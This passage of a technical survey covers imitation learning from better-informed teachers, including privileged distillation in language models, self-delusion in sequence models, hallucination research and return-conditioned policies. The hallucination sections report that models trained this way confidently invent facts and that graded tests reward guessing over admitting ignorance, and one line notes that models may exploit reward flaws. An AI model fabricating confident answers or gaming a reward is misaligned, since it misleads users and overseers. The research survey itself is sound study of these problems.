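These differences between the students are small relative to the uncertainty from 100 test runs. Meher and colleagues also note that the experts differed in both how they planned and what they knew. Still, the results show that the best-performing expert isn't necessarily the best teacher.

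### Language models that have seen the answer

A similar gap appears when a language model learns from a copy of itself. In privileged on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher is a copy of the same model with a reference solution in its prompt. At each step, training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

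Unlike the location of the winning door, the answer to a math problem follows from the question. But the student still has to work through the steps to find it, just as it would have to look behind the doors. A teacher that already has the answer doesn't need those steps and may favor tokens that skip them.

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, found such shortcuts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One trained model cited a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt. Zhang counted an average of 12.95 shortcuts per check during training and 23 at the end. The teacher's probabilities also moved away from what the student was likely to write near the end of long solutions, where the student's text had had the most time to diverge from the reference.

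Even with the reference, the teacher wasn't reliable. With four attempts per problem, it solved 90% of problems whose reference was under 128 tokens, but only 9.09% of those with references of 768 to 1,024 tokens. The lower figure equals one in 11, so it may come from very few problems.

Zhang's remedy, AR-OPD, uses two teachers. One sees the full reference solution and the other only the first half of its reasoning, without the final answer. The student's target is

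log q = log q_half + λ (log q_full − log q_half) − C

where q_half and q_full are the two teachers' probabilities for the next token, and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary method, and a smaller λ reduces the influence of the second half. This lowered the average number of shortcuts to 7.52 and the final number to 18.

| Training | Average score on seven benchmarks |
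|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 58.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 62.4 |
| Half-solution teacher | 65.2 |
| Full-solution teacher | 67.9 |
| AR-OPD | 70.3 |

So the full-solution teacher was useful despite the shortcuts, and its student did better than a student trained without any influence from the answer. AR-OPD's extra gain may be slightly overstated, because its scores on the two math benchmarks match those from the best λ for each (0.8 and 0.6), and a single λ for both would have scored a little lower. AR-OPD also requires running two teachers instead of one on every token.

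### When a privileged teacher works well

A teacher's privileged information does no harm if the student can infer it from what it has seen. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot trained to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The robot's arm often blocked the student's camera, while the teacher always knew where everything was. To compensate, the student had one clear view at the start, a prediction of how the teacher's pushes would move the objects, and a memory of what it had seen since. It succeeded in 90.7% of 511 simulated scenes, compared with 96.7% for the teacher. On a real robot, the student succeeded 90% of the time and the teacher 95%, but the student took about a third as long because the teacher had to keep withdrawing the arm to see.

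The student also did better when the teacher labeled some of the states the student had reached itself. It then succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when the same number of labels all came from the teacher's runs.

Song and colleagues show that random disturbances make a privileged teacher less useful. If a robot's movements are predictable, each new image helps the student narrow down the true state. Random disturbances make older images less informative, so uncertainty can persist however long the student watches. In simulated walking tasks without such disturbances, DAgger with a privileged teacher learned faster and performed better than reinforcement learning from images, but reinforcement learning overtook it as random motor noise increased. Giving the student more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help imitation.

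Training the teacher with more motor noise than the student would face also helped. Such a teacher tends to act similarly in similar states, so confusing two of them hurts the student's performance less. This is an easy change to try when the student is unsure about small differences in position, but it wouldn't teach a student to gather information, such as by looking behind a door. Song and colleagues didn't study tasks that require this.

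Their theory also suggests a test based on the action-prediction error. For each observation, this error is one minus the probability of the most likely action under the average policy the student would learn. These values are then averaged over the observations the student meets. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the teacher always picks a single action in each state, a student that has learned the average exactly falls short of the teacher by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps. The error can be small even when the student can't identify the state, as long as the teacher would act the same way in every state the student might be in. At the doors the error is 2/3, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

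To estimate the error, a designer can train a quick clone, let it act in the simulator, and check how well its view of each situation predicts the teacher's choice. The designer should use the clone's own runs because, in the teacher's runs, earlier actions reveal what the teacher knew. A student that learns to rely on those actions falls into self-delusion, treating its own actions as evidence of the hidden facts. A more direct check is to change the hidden facts in the simulator while holding the student's view fixed. If the teacher's action changes, the student can't copy it in that situation.

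A student's high error in imitating its teacher isn't always harmful, because the teacher may be choosing between equally good actions. Poor performance may also have causes other than missing information. Mammadov and colleagues checked this by retraining the students in their comparison with the missing information restored. All the imitation methods then matched or came close to their teachers, so their earlier failures came mainly from the missing information. If a student still does badly with all the teacher's information, the designer should look for an ordinary training problem, such as too little data or covariate shift, before changing what information the teacher gets.

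## Sequence models that imitate better-informed authors

A clone that can't see a hidden fact, like the one in the blood-pressure example, has to guess. If its input also includes its own earlier actions, it can then treat its guess as evidence about what a better-informed author knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

The problem affects sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from everything before it. A language model, for example, chooses each word by reading the text so far, including the words it has already written. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car trained on drivers who heard the weather forecast and slowed down for ice. The training data omits the forecast, so a driver's speed is a good clue to it. A car that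 happens to be going fast may then infer from its own speed that there is no ice.

### One press of a switch

Suppose one of two switches, left or right, is correct, with equal probability. The demonstrator knows which one and presses it every time. After each press, a light that is accurate 75% of the time shows "correct" or "wrong". A model trained on these sessions must then press a switch itself. It picks left at random, and the light shows "wrong".

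Let θ be the correct switch, a the press and o the light. The model chose a without knowing θ, so the press says nothing about θ, and only the light counts as evidence:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

left: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125

right: 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375

Left therefore has a 25% chance of being correct. But a model that simply continues the recorded sequence updates as if the demonstrator had pressed the switch:

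P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

left: 0.5 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.125

right: 0.5 × 0 × 0.75 = 0

The extra factor, P(a | θ), is the probability that the demonstrator would press a. Since the demonstrator never presses the wrong switch, the model still assigns probability 1 to left, which implies that the light showed "wrong" because it was faulty. This would not change however many more times the light showed "wrong".

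The second formula correctly predicts what the demonstrator does. Left is correct in about 200 of 400 recorded sessions, and in about 50 of those the light mistakenly shows "wrong" after the first press. The demonstrator presses left again in all 50. A model that follows "left, wrong" with another "left" fits the record perfectly, so neither more sessions nor a larger model would help.

The record also doesn't determine which formula to use. If pressing a switch made it the correct one, the second formula would be right for the model's own presses too. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the model needs the causal order as well as the data.

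### When a wrong guess sticks

If demonstrators sometimes err, the model stays somewhat uncertain about which switch is correct. Suppose the demonstrator presses the correct switch 90% of the time. Each press of the left switch then multiplies the odds in favor of left by 9, and each "wrong" light divides them by 3. The model gives left a 75% chance after one press followed by a "wrong" light, and a 90% chance after two, even though the light showed "wrong" both times.

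The outcome of a long session depends on whether the demonstrator or the light is more reliable. A model that wrongly infers that the left switch is correct presses it as often as a demonstrator would if it were correct, and then counts those presses as further evidence for left. If the light is more reliable, its evidence eventually corrects the mistake. If the demonstrator is more reliable, the model can stay with the wrong switch forever, so imitating a better demonstrator can make self-delusion worse.

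*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports similar thresholds in simulations with five levers and 2,000 pulls. A small change in the error rate of the demonstrator or the feedback could make a clone go from matching the demonstrator to repeating its first choice indefinitely, and that choice was right one time in five. A learner that used the first formula matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

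They call this repetition "latching" and note that engineers have reported it in steering, braking and acceleration. It looks like the copycat driving described in the section on instruments, but latching can persist even with unlimited data when the actions reveal a hidden fact. It does little harm when the observations soon reveal the fact anyway.

### Learning from the model's own situations

Counterfactual teaching, the remedy Ortega and colleagues propose, needs a demonstrator who can watch the model act. The model presses a switch, the light responds, and the demonstrator, who knows the correct switch, says which switch they would press next. Training raises the probability of the demonstrator's answer but leaves the model's own press in the history.

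In 400 such sessions, the model first presses left in about 200, and left is correct in 100 of those. The light shows "wrong" in 25 of the 100 sessions where left is correct and in 75 of the 100 where it is not. After "left, wrong", the demonstrator therefore answers "left" 25 times and "right" 75 times, so the model learns the correct 25% probability for "left" without anyone programming the formula.

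In practice this is close to DAgger, in which a teacher labels the states a student reaches. Engineers usually use DAgger to correct covariate shift, and they need it less as the student's predictions improve. But when the demonstrator knows a fact that is hidden from the student, the labels remain necessary however well the student predicts the demonstrator's recorded behavior.

Ortega and colleagues also compared the two formulas on a problem with five levers, where the demonstrator chose the best one 60% of the time. They show three runs of 20 pulls for each formula. With the recorded-sequence formula, the model settled on a wrong lever in two runs. With the other formula, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

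Swamy and colleagues prove a long-run guarantee for learners that train on the results of their own actions. The hidden fact must stay fixed during a session, the history must eventually reveal it, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The average imitation gap per step then approaches at most εH, where ε is the learner's error late in a session and H is the most reward the demonstrator can lose in recovering from one mistake. The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from the whole session, so early mistakes still count. The guarantee also covers GAIL, which trains in a simulator and doesn't need to query the demonstrator.

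In their test with the HalfCheetah robot, only the demonstrator saw the target speed. A clone that saw the last five time steps performed worse than one that saw only the present. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with enough time it predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it. With the Ant robot, the simulation revealed the target speed after 200 steps. Every learner's error then fell, and DAgger's fell the most.

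Vuorio and colleagues avoid questioning the demonstrator by inferring the hidden fact from how the environment responds:

1. A policy that can't see the hidden fact explores the environment. Its actions carry no information about the fact, so a neural network learns to infer it from the responses alone.
2. This network estimates the hidden fact in each recorded demonstration.
3. A second network clones the demonstrator's actions from the state and the estimate.
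4. When the model acts, it updates the estimate as the environment responds.

With the two switches, the first network would learn to judge by the lights and ignore who pressed what.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks: a lunar lander whose controls were sometimes swapped, HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, and Ant with a hidden destination. The method clearly beat ordinary cloning from histories, matched DAgger on two tasks, and came close on Ant, where the robot may set off in the wrong direction. GAIL beat ordinary cloning only on the lander, so the guarantee for such methods is hard to achieve in practice.

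The method needs access to the environment, and the hidden fact must stay the same throughout a session, so it doesn't apply to a road that is icy only in places. Vuorio and colleagues prove that recorded demonstrations alone are enough if each is infinitely long and includes every combination of state and action infinitely often. A demonstrator who never presses the wrong switch violates this condition.

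The instrument method of Shao and colleagues learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, but it removes only noise and leaves self-delusion in place. The two-switch example has no noise to remove, so the method would produce the same clone that stays with the left switch.

### Authors who know more than the model

In a conversation, a language model's words are its actions, and the user's words are its observations. The hidden facts are whatever the people who wrote the training text had read, seen or intended. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and picks "Maxwell" at random. That name is then part of the text the model reads. Most people who name a paper's author have a reason for choosing that name, so the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper.

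Self-delusion can explain why a model sticks to a false statement, but not why it made the statement instead of admitting that it didn't know. The researcher Leo Gao offered an explanation in a 2021 post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Suppose a company trains a model on chats in which its staff could see each customer's account and had to ask for details only 5% of the time. The model can't see the accounts and should nearly always ask, but it learns to ask in 5% of chats and invent the details in the rest.

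Like the clones in earlier sections, the model averages over the hidden facts. Gao points out that sampling from this average is equivalent to picking some hidden facts at random and then writing what an author who knew them would write. The output is therefore a guess, written in the confident tone of someone who has checked. Gao stresses that if engineers forget to supply a fact, nothing in the output reveals the omission.

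The same argument applies to differences in ability. People who are good at mental arithmetic rarely use a calculator, and a model that copies them will use one too rarely if its own arithmetic is worse. Conversely, a model that has more knowledge than its demonstrators will copy their requests for information it doesn't need.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed the problem in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he described two types of hallucination, including "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites both Gao and Schulman for the conjecture that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up.

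### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested this conjecture on a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a language model from Google. They asked the model factual questions, such as where a town is located, and sampled 170 answers to each. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

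The copies learned the unknown facts slowly, and their accuracy on the test fell as they did. A simple regression explained 86% of the variation:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the copy had learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown facts, learning them should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. The effect was smaller for kinds of questions that didn't appear in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown facts.

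These results support the conjecture only in part. The copies were not trained to say "I don't know", so we can't tell from their errors whether they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Some of the damage also looks like forgetting. After 50 passes through a set of only unknown facts, accuracy on the best-known facts was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% at the best stopping point. A model that had only learned to guess when ignorant would still get the best-known facts right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Sun and colleagues found that models that had learned new facts also gave the answers to those facts a higher probability in unrelated contexts, which could explain the drop.

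In a second experiment, which comes closer to Gao's argument, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of the training questions with "I don't know". The table divides the test questions by result, with figures calculated from the accuracy and the share of questions answered.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
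| "I don't know" for unknown facts, best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, training on the new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about a sixth of the correct ones. Training on the true answers was therefore worse for avoiding false statements than training on admissions of ignorance.

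Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They argue that a model can't learn a separate answer for each unfamiliar question, so it learns the single "blind guess" that does best across all of them and gives that guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

To check this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached half B and half C, whatever the right answer was. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were also spread evenly.

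They then used trivia questions to rule out the possibility that any exposure to "I don't know" makes a model more cautious. One model was trained to give this answer only on unfamiliar questions, and it gave it more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another was trained to give it equally often but on randomly chosen questions, and it answered "I don't know" as often on easy questions as on hard ones. The labels therefore have to reflect which questions the model can answer rather than what the labeler knows.

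The same principle shows a limit of counterfactual teaching. A teacher who knows the answer can label the model's own text to stop it from treating its guesses as evidence. But if the teacher always supplies the answer, the model still learns to state an answer when it doesn't know it.

### Rare facts and test scores

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination without reference to what authors know. They argue that the statistics of pretraining lead models to produce false statements even if every training text is true, and that these errors persist because of how later tests are graded.

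The first half of the argument compares writing with a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. If it often gets these decisions wrong, it must also write false statements:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

V is the number of plausible statements that are valid, E is the number that are false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

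This implies a rough minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that writes about birthdays as the training authors did must write about such people just as often. It can only guess their dates, with a one in 365 chance of being right each time, so it gets at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

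The result depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, uses a stricter definition under which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

For birthdays, this half of the account is close to Gao's. The author of an obituary knew the date and the model doesn't, but the model has learned to write like the author. Gao says that cloning doesn't reward calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that pretraining produces it, but they mean different things by the word. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability is perfectly calibrated, yet when it writes down one of them, the sentence reads as if someone had looked it up.

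The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is about tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the table above, the model trained on true answers scores 43.0 under this grading at its best stopping point, and the more cautious one scores 36.3. If each wrong answer lost a point, the scores would be −14.0 and 13.9.

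Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above t.

If models make false statements because they copy better-informed authors, changing the demonstrations should reduce those statements even when nobody grades the model. Changing the penalties should reduce them even without demonstrations if the cause is grading. Kang and colleagues' experiments support both predictions. Their supervised training used no scores, and changing the labels on unfamiliar questions was enough to replace wrong answers with "I don't know".

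They also trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored 0, they increasingly declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives this second scheme a confidence threshold of 60% for answering.

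So either cause alone can produce confident guessing, at least in a small model. The experiments don't show which matters more in current commercial models, which go through both kinds of training. Zhang's 2026 experiments with privileged distillation, described in the previous section, add evidence for imitation as a cause, since shortcuts became less common when the reference solution influenced the student less.

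Neither account covers every error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the prompt contained all the information needed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model poorly suited to the task, but this one also resembles Gao's calculator example, because people who can see the letters don't need to write out the count.

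### Retraining on the model's own outputs

Language models usually receive further training after learning to imitate text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the model writes answers, people or a reward model score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Douglas and colleagues argue that such training can reduce self-delusion, because the model learns what follows its own actions rather than the actions of the authors it imitated.

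The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated 15-switch padlock. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, and the other five changed between games. The demonstrators always knew the full code, so they opened the lock in every recorded game. A model trained on these games learned the ten fixed settings, guessed the rest, and predicted that the lock would open. The researchers then had the model play, labeled its failures as failures, and trained it further on those games.

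| Model | Delusion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on demonstrations | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Further trained on its own games | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not measured | 0.05% |

The delusion score measures how far the model's predictions about opening the lock are from the true chances. Retraining corrected most of the false confidence but hardly improved the success rate, because the model still didn't have the code. The demonstrations were still useful, because the model learned the fixed settings from them far more efficiently than from random play.

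Correct labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's unlabeled output enters its next training set, training on it will reinforce the model's mistakes. If a model writes a web page that names Maxwell as the author, the page looks just like one whose writer had checked. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a related kind of training, in which a teacher gives feedback on text the student wrote, and argue that this training is optimal when the feedback is noisy.

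A reward model can also lack the facts it needs to judge an answer. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models to recognize correct answers using only true statements as the unfamiliar examples, the models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct even when they were false. When all the unfamiliar examples were false, the models rated even true unfamiliar answers as incorrect. Overrating false answers did more damage in later training than underrating true ones, so Kang and colleagues designed reward models to avoid overrating unfamiliar claims. Language models trained with these wrote more accurate biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models.

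Gao expected reinforcement learning to help for a similar reason, since an overconfident model receives less reward. But he warned that a model may exploit flaws in the reward. Developers often guard against this by penalizing the model for moving away from the original clone. The usual penalty also applies to changes that correct false confidence, so it can preserve the overconfidence the clone learned from the authors it imitates.

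## Policies conditioned on high returns

The demonstrators in earlier sections knew a hidden fact before they acted. Return-conditioned policies can make demonstrators appear to have such knowledge when they had none. The learner trains a model to predict the action that preceded a given return, then conditions it on a high return, which in effect selects the episodes that ended well. Some of those episodes ended well through luck, and without the unlucky episodes for comparison, the demonstrators' choices look as if they foresaw the luck.

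### Rewards as commands

Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts the reward that each action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposes using the reward as an input instead. The agent receives a command to get a certain reward within a certain time, and it outputs an action. The training examples come from the agent's past behavior. If the agent turned left and earned 7 points over the next 20 steps, turning left becomes the correct response to "get 7 points in 20 steps". Every pair of start and end times provides an example, so a run of 1,000 steps provides about half a million.

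*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed logs, using the type of network behind GPT language models. The network takes the recent states and actions, along with the reward still to come at each step, and predicts the next action. To run it, the operator sets a target return and subtracts each reward as it arrives. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, it scored 74.7 on average, where 100 is an expert's score. CQL, a strong conventional method, scored 63.9, and behavior cloning scored 46.4. Cloning only the highest-scoring part of a log often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer, which suggests that conditioning on a high return has much the same effect as discarding the other episodes.

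However, these robots behave predictably. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that most benchmarks for learning from logs are deterministic or nearly so. In such tasks, actions that worked once will work again.

### Asking for ten

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what the model learns from unlimited data:

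π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here g is the requested return, and β is the logging policy, which produced the data (not the discount factor of earlier sections). P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed action a in state s. The formula compares how often each action led to g, but does not account for the other returns that action led to.

Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 10 with probability 0.1 and −5 otherwise, so its average reward is −3.5. The log contains 500 episodes of each.

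| Request | Chance of gambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (clone the whole log) | 50% | −1.25 |
| A return of exactly 1 | 0% | 1 |
| A return of at least 1 | 9% | 0.59 |
| A return of 10 | 100% | −3.5 |

A policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles, because everyone in the log who got 10 did so by gambling. Conditioning on the highest recorded return therefore produces the worst possible policy, and a larger log would not change this.

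Conditioning on a return of exactly 1 works in this example only because the gamble never pays 1. Paster and colleagues describe a different case, a log that contains equal numbers of three actions. One always pays 1, and another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 averages −0.17, because it takes this gamble a third of the time, matching the gamble's share of the logged returns of 1.

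The confounding is easier to see if we suppose that a draw before each episode settles whether the gamble would win, even if the person then takes the safe action. The gamble would have won in about 50 of the 500 safe episodes, and it did win in 50 of the 500 gambles. In the full log, people gambled about half the time whatever the draw. Keeping only the returns of at least 1 removes the 450 losing gambles. In the remaining episodes, people gambled in half of the roughly 100 cases where the gamble would win and in none of the roughly 450 where it would lose, as if they had seen the draw before choosing.

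The action and luck both affect the return, which makes the return a collider in a causal diagram, so selecting on it makes the two statistically dependent. The mistake resembles self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, except that here the false evidence comes from the requested return.

### When the request is reliable

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works in nearly deterministic environments. Suppose an episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and each action has its usual result except with probability ε. Suppose also that at least a share α of logged episodes from each starting state achieved the requested return, and that the request falls by each reward received. The policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

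ε (1/α + 2) H²

The factor 1/α reflects the risk of requesting a very high return, since a very rare return is more likely to be due to luck. If ε is zero and the log contains the best achievable return, requesting that return gives an optimal policy.

In a random environment, there may be no target return that produces the best policy. In one example, a good action gives a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and a bad one in 10%, and the reward is otherwise 0. The logging policy chose the good action only 10% of the time, so each action accounts for 9 successes per 100 episodes. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time. It averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on a return of 0 would do worse.

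The method can also need an impractical amount of data when the logging policy is the only source of randomness. In another of their examples, the first action leads down one of two roads. On the better road, a certain action earns 1 per step, but the logging policy takes it on only a tenth of steps. On the worse road, the policy earns 0.5 on about half the steps. Moderate totals are more common on the worse road, so only a request above H/2, which is impossible on that road, favors the better one. With 20 steps, fewer than one logged episode in ten billion would have such a total. Conventional methods avoid this problem because they can combine single steps from different episodes.

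Schmidhuber's agent can also collect new episodes, relabel them with what happened, and retrain on them. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make an optimal policy worse. In the paper's example, an agent is told to reach one of two places, chosen with equal probability. It has one action for each place, which leads there with probability 0.6 and to the other place with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the action for the commanded place and succeeds 60% of the time.

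Retraining pools the episodes from both commands, so the two actions are equally common in the data. Of the episodes that ended at a given place, 60% began with the matching action. The new policy therefore takes that action only 60% of the time and succeeds in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and further rounds of retraining don't change this rate.

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains the general pattern. Each round first averages the agent's behavior over all commands, then gives more weight to the actions that achieved the given command. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can hurt more than the reweighting helps. The paper proves that performance can fall in every round, and it proposes a modification that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

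Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that the method comes close to optimal behavior when the environment is close enough to deterministic. This helps explain its success with simulated robots. They also give an example of a more random environment in which a tiny change in the probabilities makes performance change abruptly.

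### Taking luck out of the request

Schmidhuber's original report already suggested commanding an expected reward when the environment is random. Paster and colleagues developed a way to do this for whole episodes, called ESPER:

1. A neural network sorts the logged episodes into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help to predict the environment's next state. Episodes that differ only in luck should then end up in the same cluster.
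2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict the action from the state and the cluster's average return, in place of the episode's own return.

In the example with 500 gambles, the winning and losing gambles would share a cluster with an average return of −3.5, and the safe episodes would have an average return of 1. A policy asked for the highest available average would then choose the safe action. Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained in this way reliably achieves a request only if knowing the request would not improve predictions of the next state from the earlier states and actions.

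They tested ESPER on their gambling problem and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent neglected the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the logged games came from a player who always played there. The other game was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible score in each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
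|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the Decision Transformer is doubtful, because the paper's text gives the method's average as no more than 0.2. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not improve the Decision Transformer, while ESPER's results moved closer to the requested return. ESPER's drawback is that its clustering depends on a good model of the environment and on adversarial training, which can be unstable.

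*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections to ESPER. ESPER checks for luck in the next state but not in the reward, and it can merge two very different behaviors that have the same average return, even though a mixture of the two may work worse than either.

Their method replaces the return with a code z, a short list of numbers that a network computes from the rest of the episode. The code may describe what the agent will do but not how lucky it will be. Formally, once the history and the current action are known, z must carry no information about the next reward or state:

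MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_{t+1} ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Training penalizes codes that help predict either result. Another network estimates the average return for each code. To act, the learner samples many codes, picks the one with the highest estimate, and follows the policy for that code. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the policy's true average return if training satisfies the constraints exactly.

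They tested the method on the problem above in which the log rarely contains the good action. With 1,000 samples, it came close to the best possible reward, while return conditioning chose at random. They also tested it on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent slips on ice. When the logged actions were mostly random, the Decision Transformer did little better than cloning the log, but the new method still learned reasonable policies. It also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with added noise. Like the Decision Transformer, the new method can't combine the good parts of different episodes.

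In games, policies conditioned on high returns need a further change, because a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier method that replaces the return with the lowest return an opponent could force. According to the paper, this method computes the worst case accurately only if the game itself has no randomness.

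ESPER and Dichotomy of Control remove the confounding that selection creates, but not confounding that was already in the log. Suppose the original gamblers could see the draw and gambled only when they would win. Every logged gamble would then have paid 10, so both methods would gamble every time and earn −3.5. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that rewards and transitions in the log match those the learner will face. If the people whose decisions were logged may have had privileged information, the log's averages need bounds like those described in the section on logged decisions.

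### Imitating successes safely

Many language model developers use a simpler form of selection, in which they sample answers, keep the correct ones and train on those. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this never lowers the success rate if the label "success" matches the true objective and the model learns the selected behavior exactly. Unlike in the two-place example, every episode here serves the same goal, so there are no conflicting commands to average.

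The improvement can be tiny, though. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the log contains them equally often, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo shows that the relative gain depends on how much the success rate varies between the actions in the log. The relative gain also equals a measure of how much the policy changed, so developers can check for a negligible gain without running the new policy.

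When returns are numbers instead of successes and failures, Russo suggests rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the gambling example, −5, 1 and 10 become 0, 0.4 and 1. The gamble then succeeds 10% of the time and the safe action 40%, so the policy conditioned on success gambles 20% of the time and has an average return of 0.1 on the original scale. Each further round, with fresh data, divides the odds of gambling by four.

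Keeping every return of at least 1 does better in a single round, with an average of 0.59, but keeping only returns of 10 does very badly. Russo finds the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 actions, where moderately high thresholds beat the faithful labels but very high ones favor actions whose returns vary widely but average poorly.

Text generation itself leaves little room for luck, because the chosen word always appears. Luck affects agents that use outside tools more. In experiments where tools failed at random, *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) attributes 33–38% of the variation in reward to luck at the start of training, and 44–53% after 100 training steps. These agents learned by reinforcement learning. To correct for luck, the paper proposes comparing attempts that met the same faults, but this method missed its preset target for faster learning because one of three runs showed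 no gain. *Look Back* (2026) proves that a related way of canceling luck reduces noise only when luck is a large enough part of the return.

### Inferring a taste for risk from successful demonstrations

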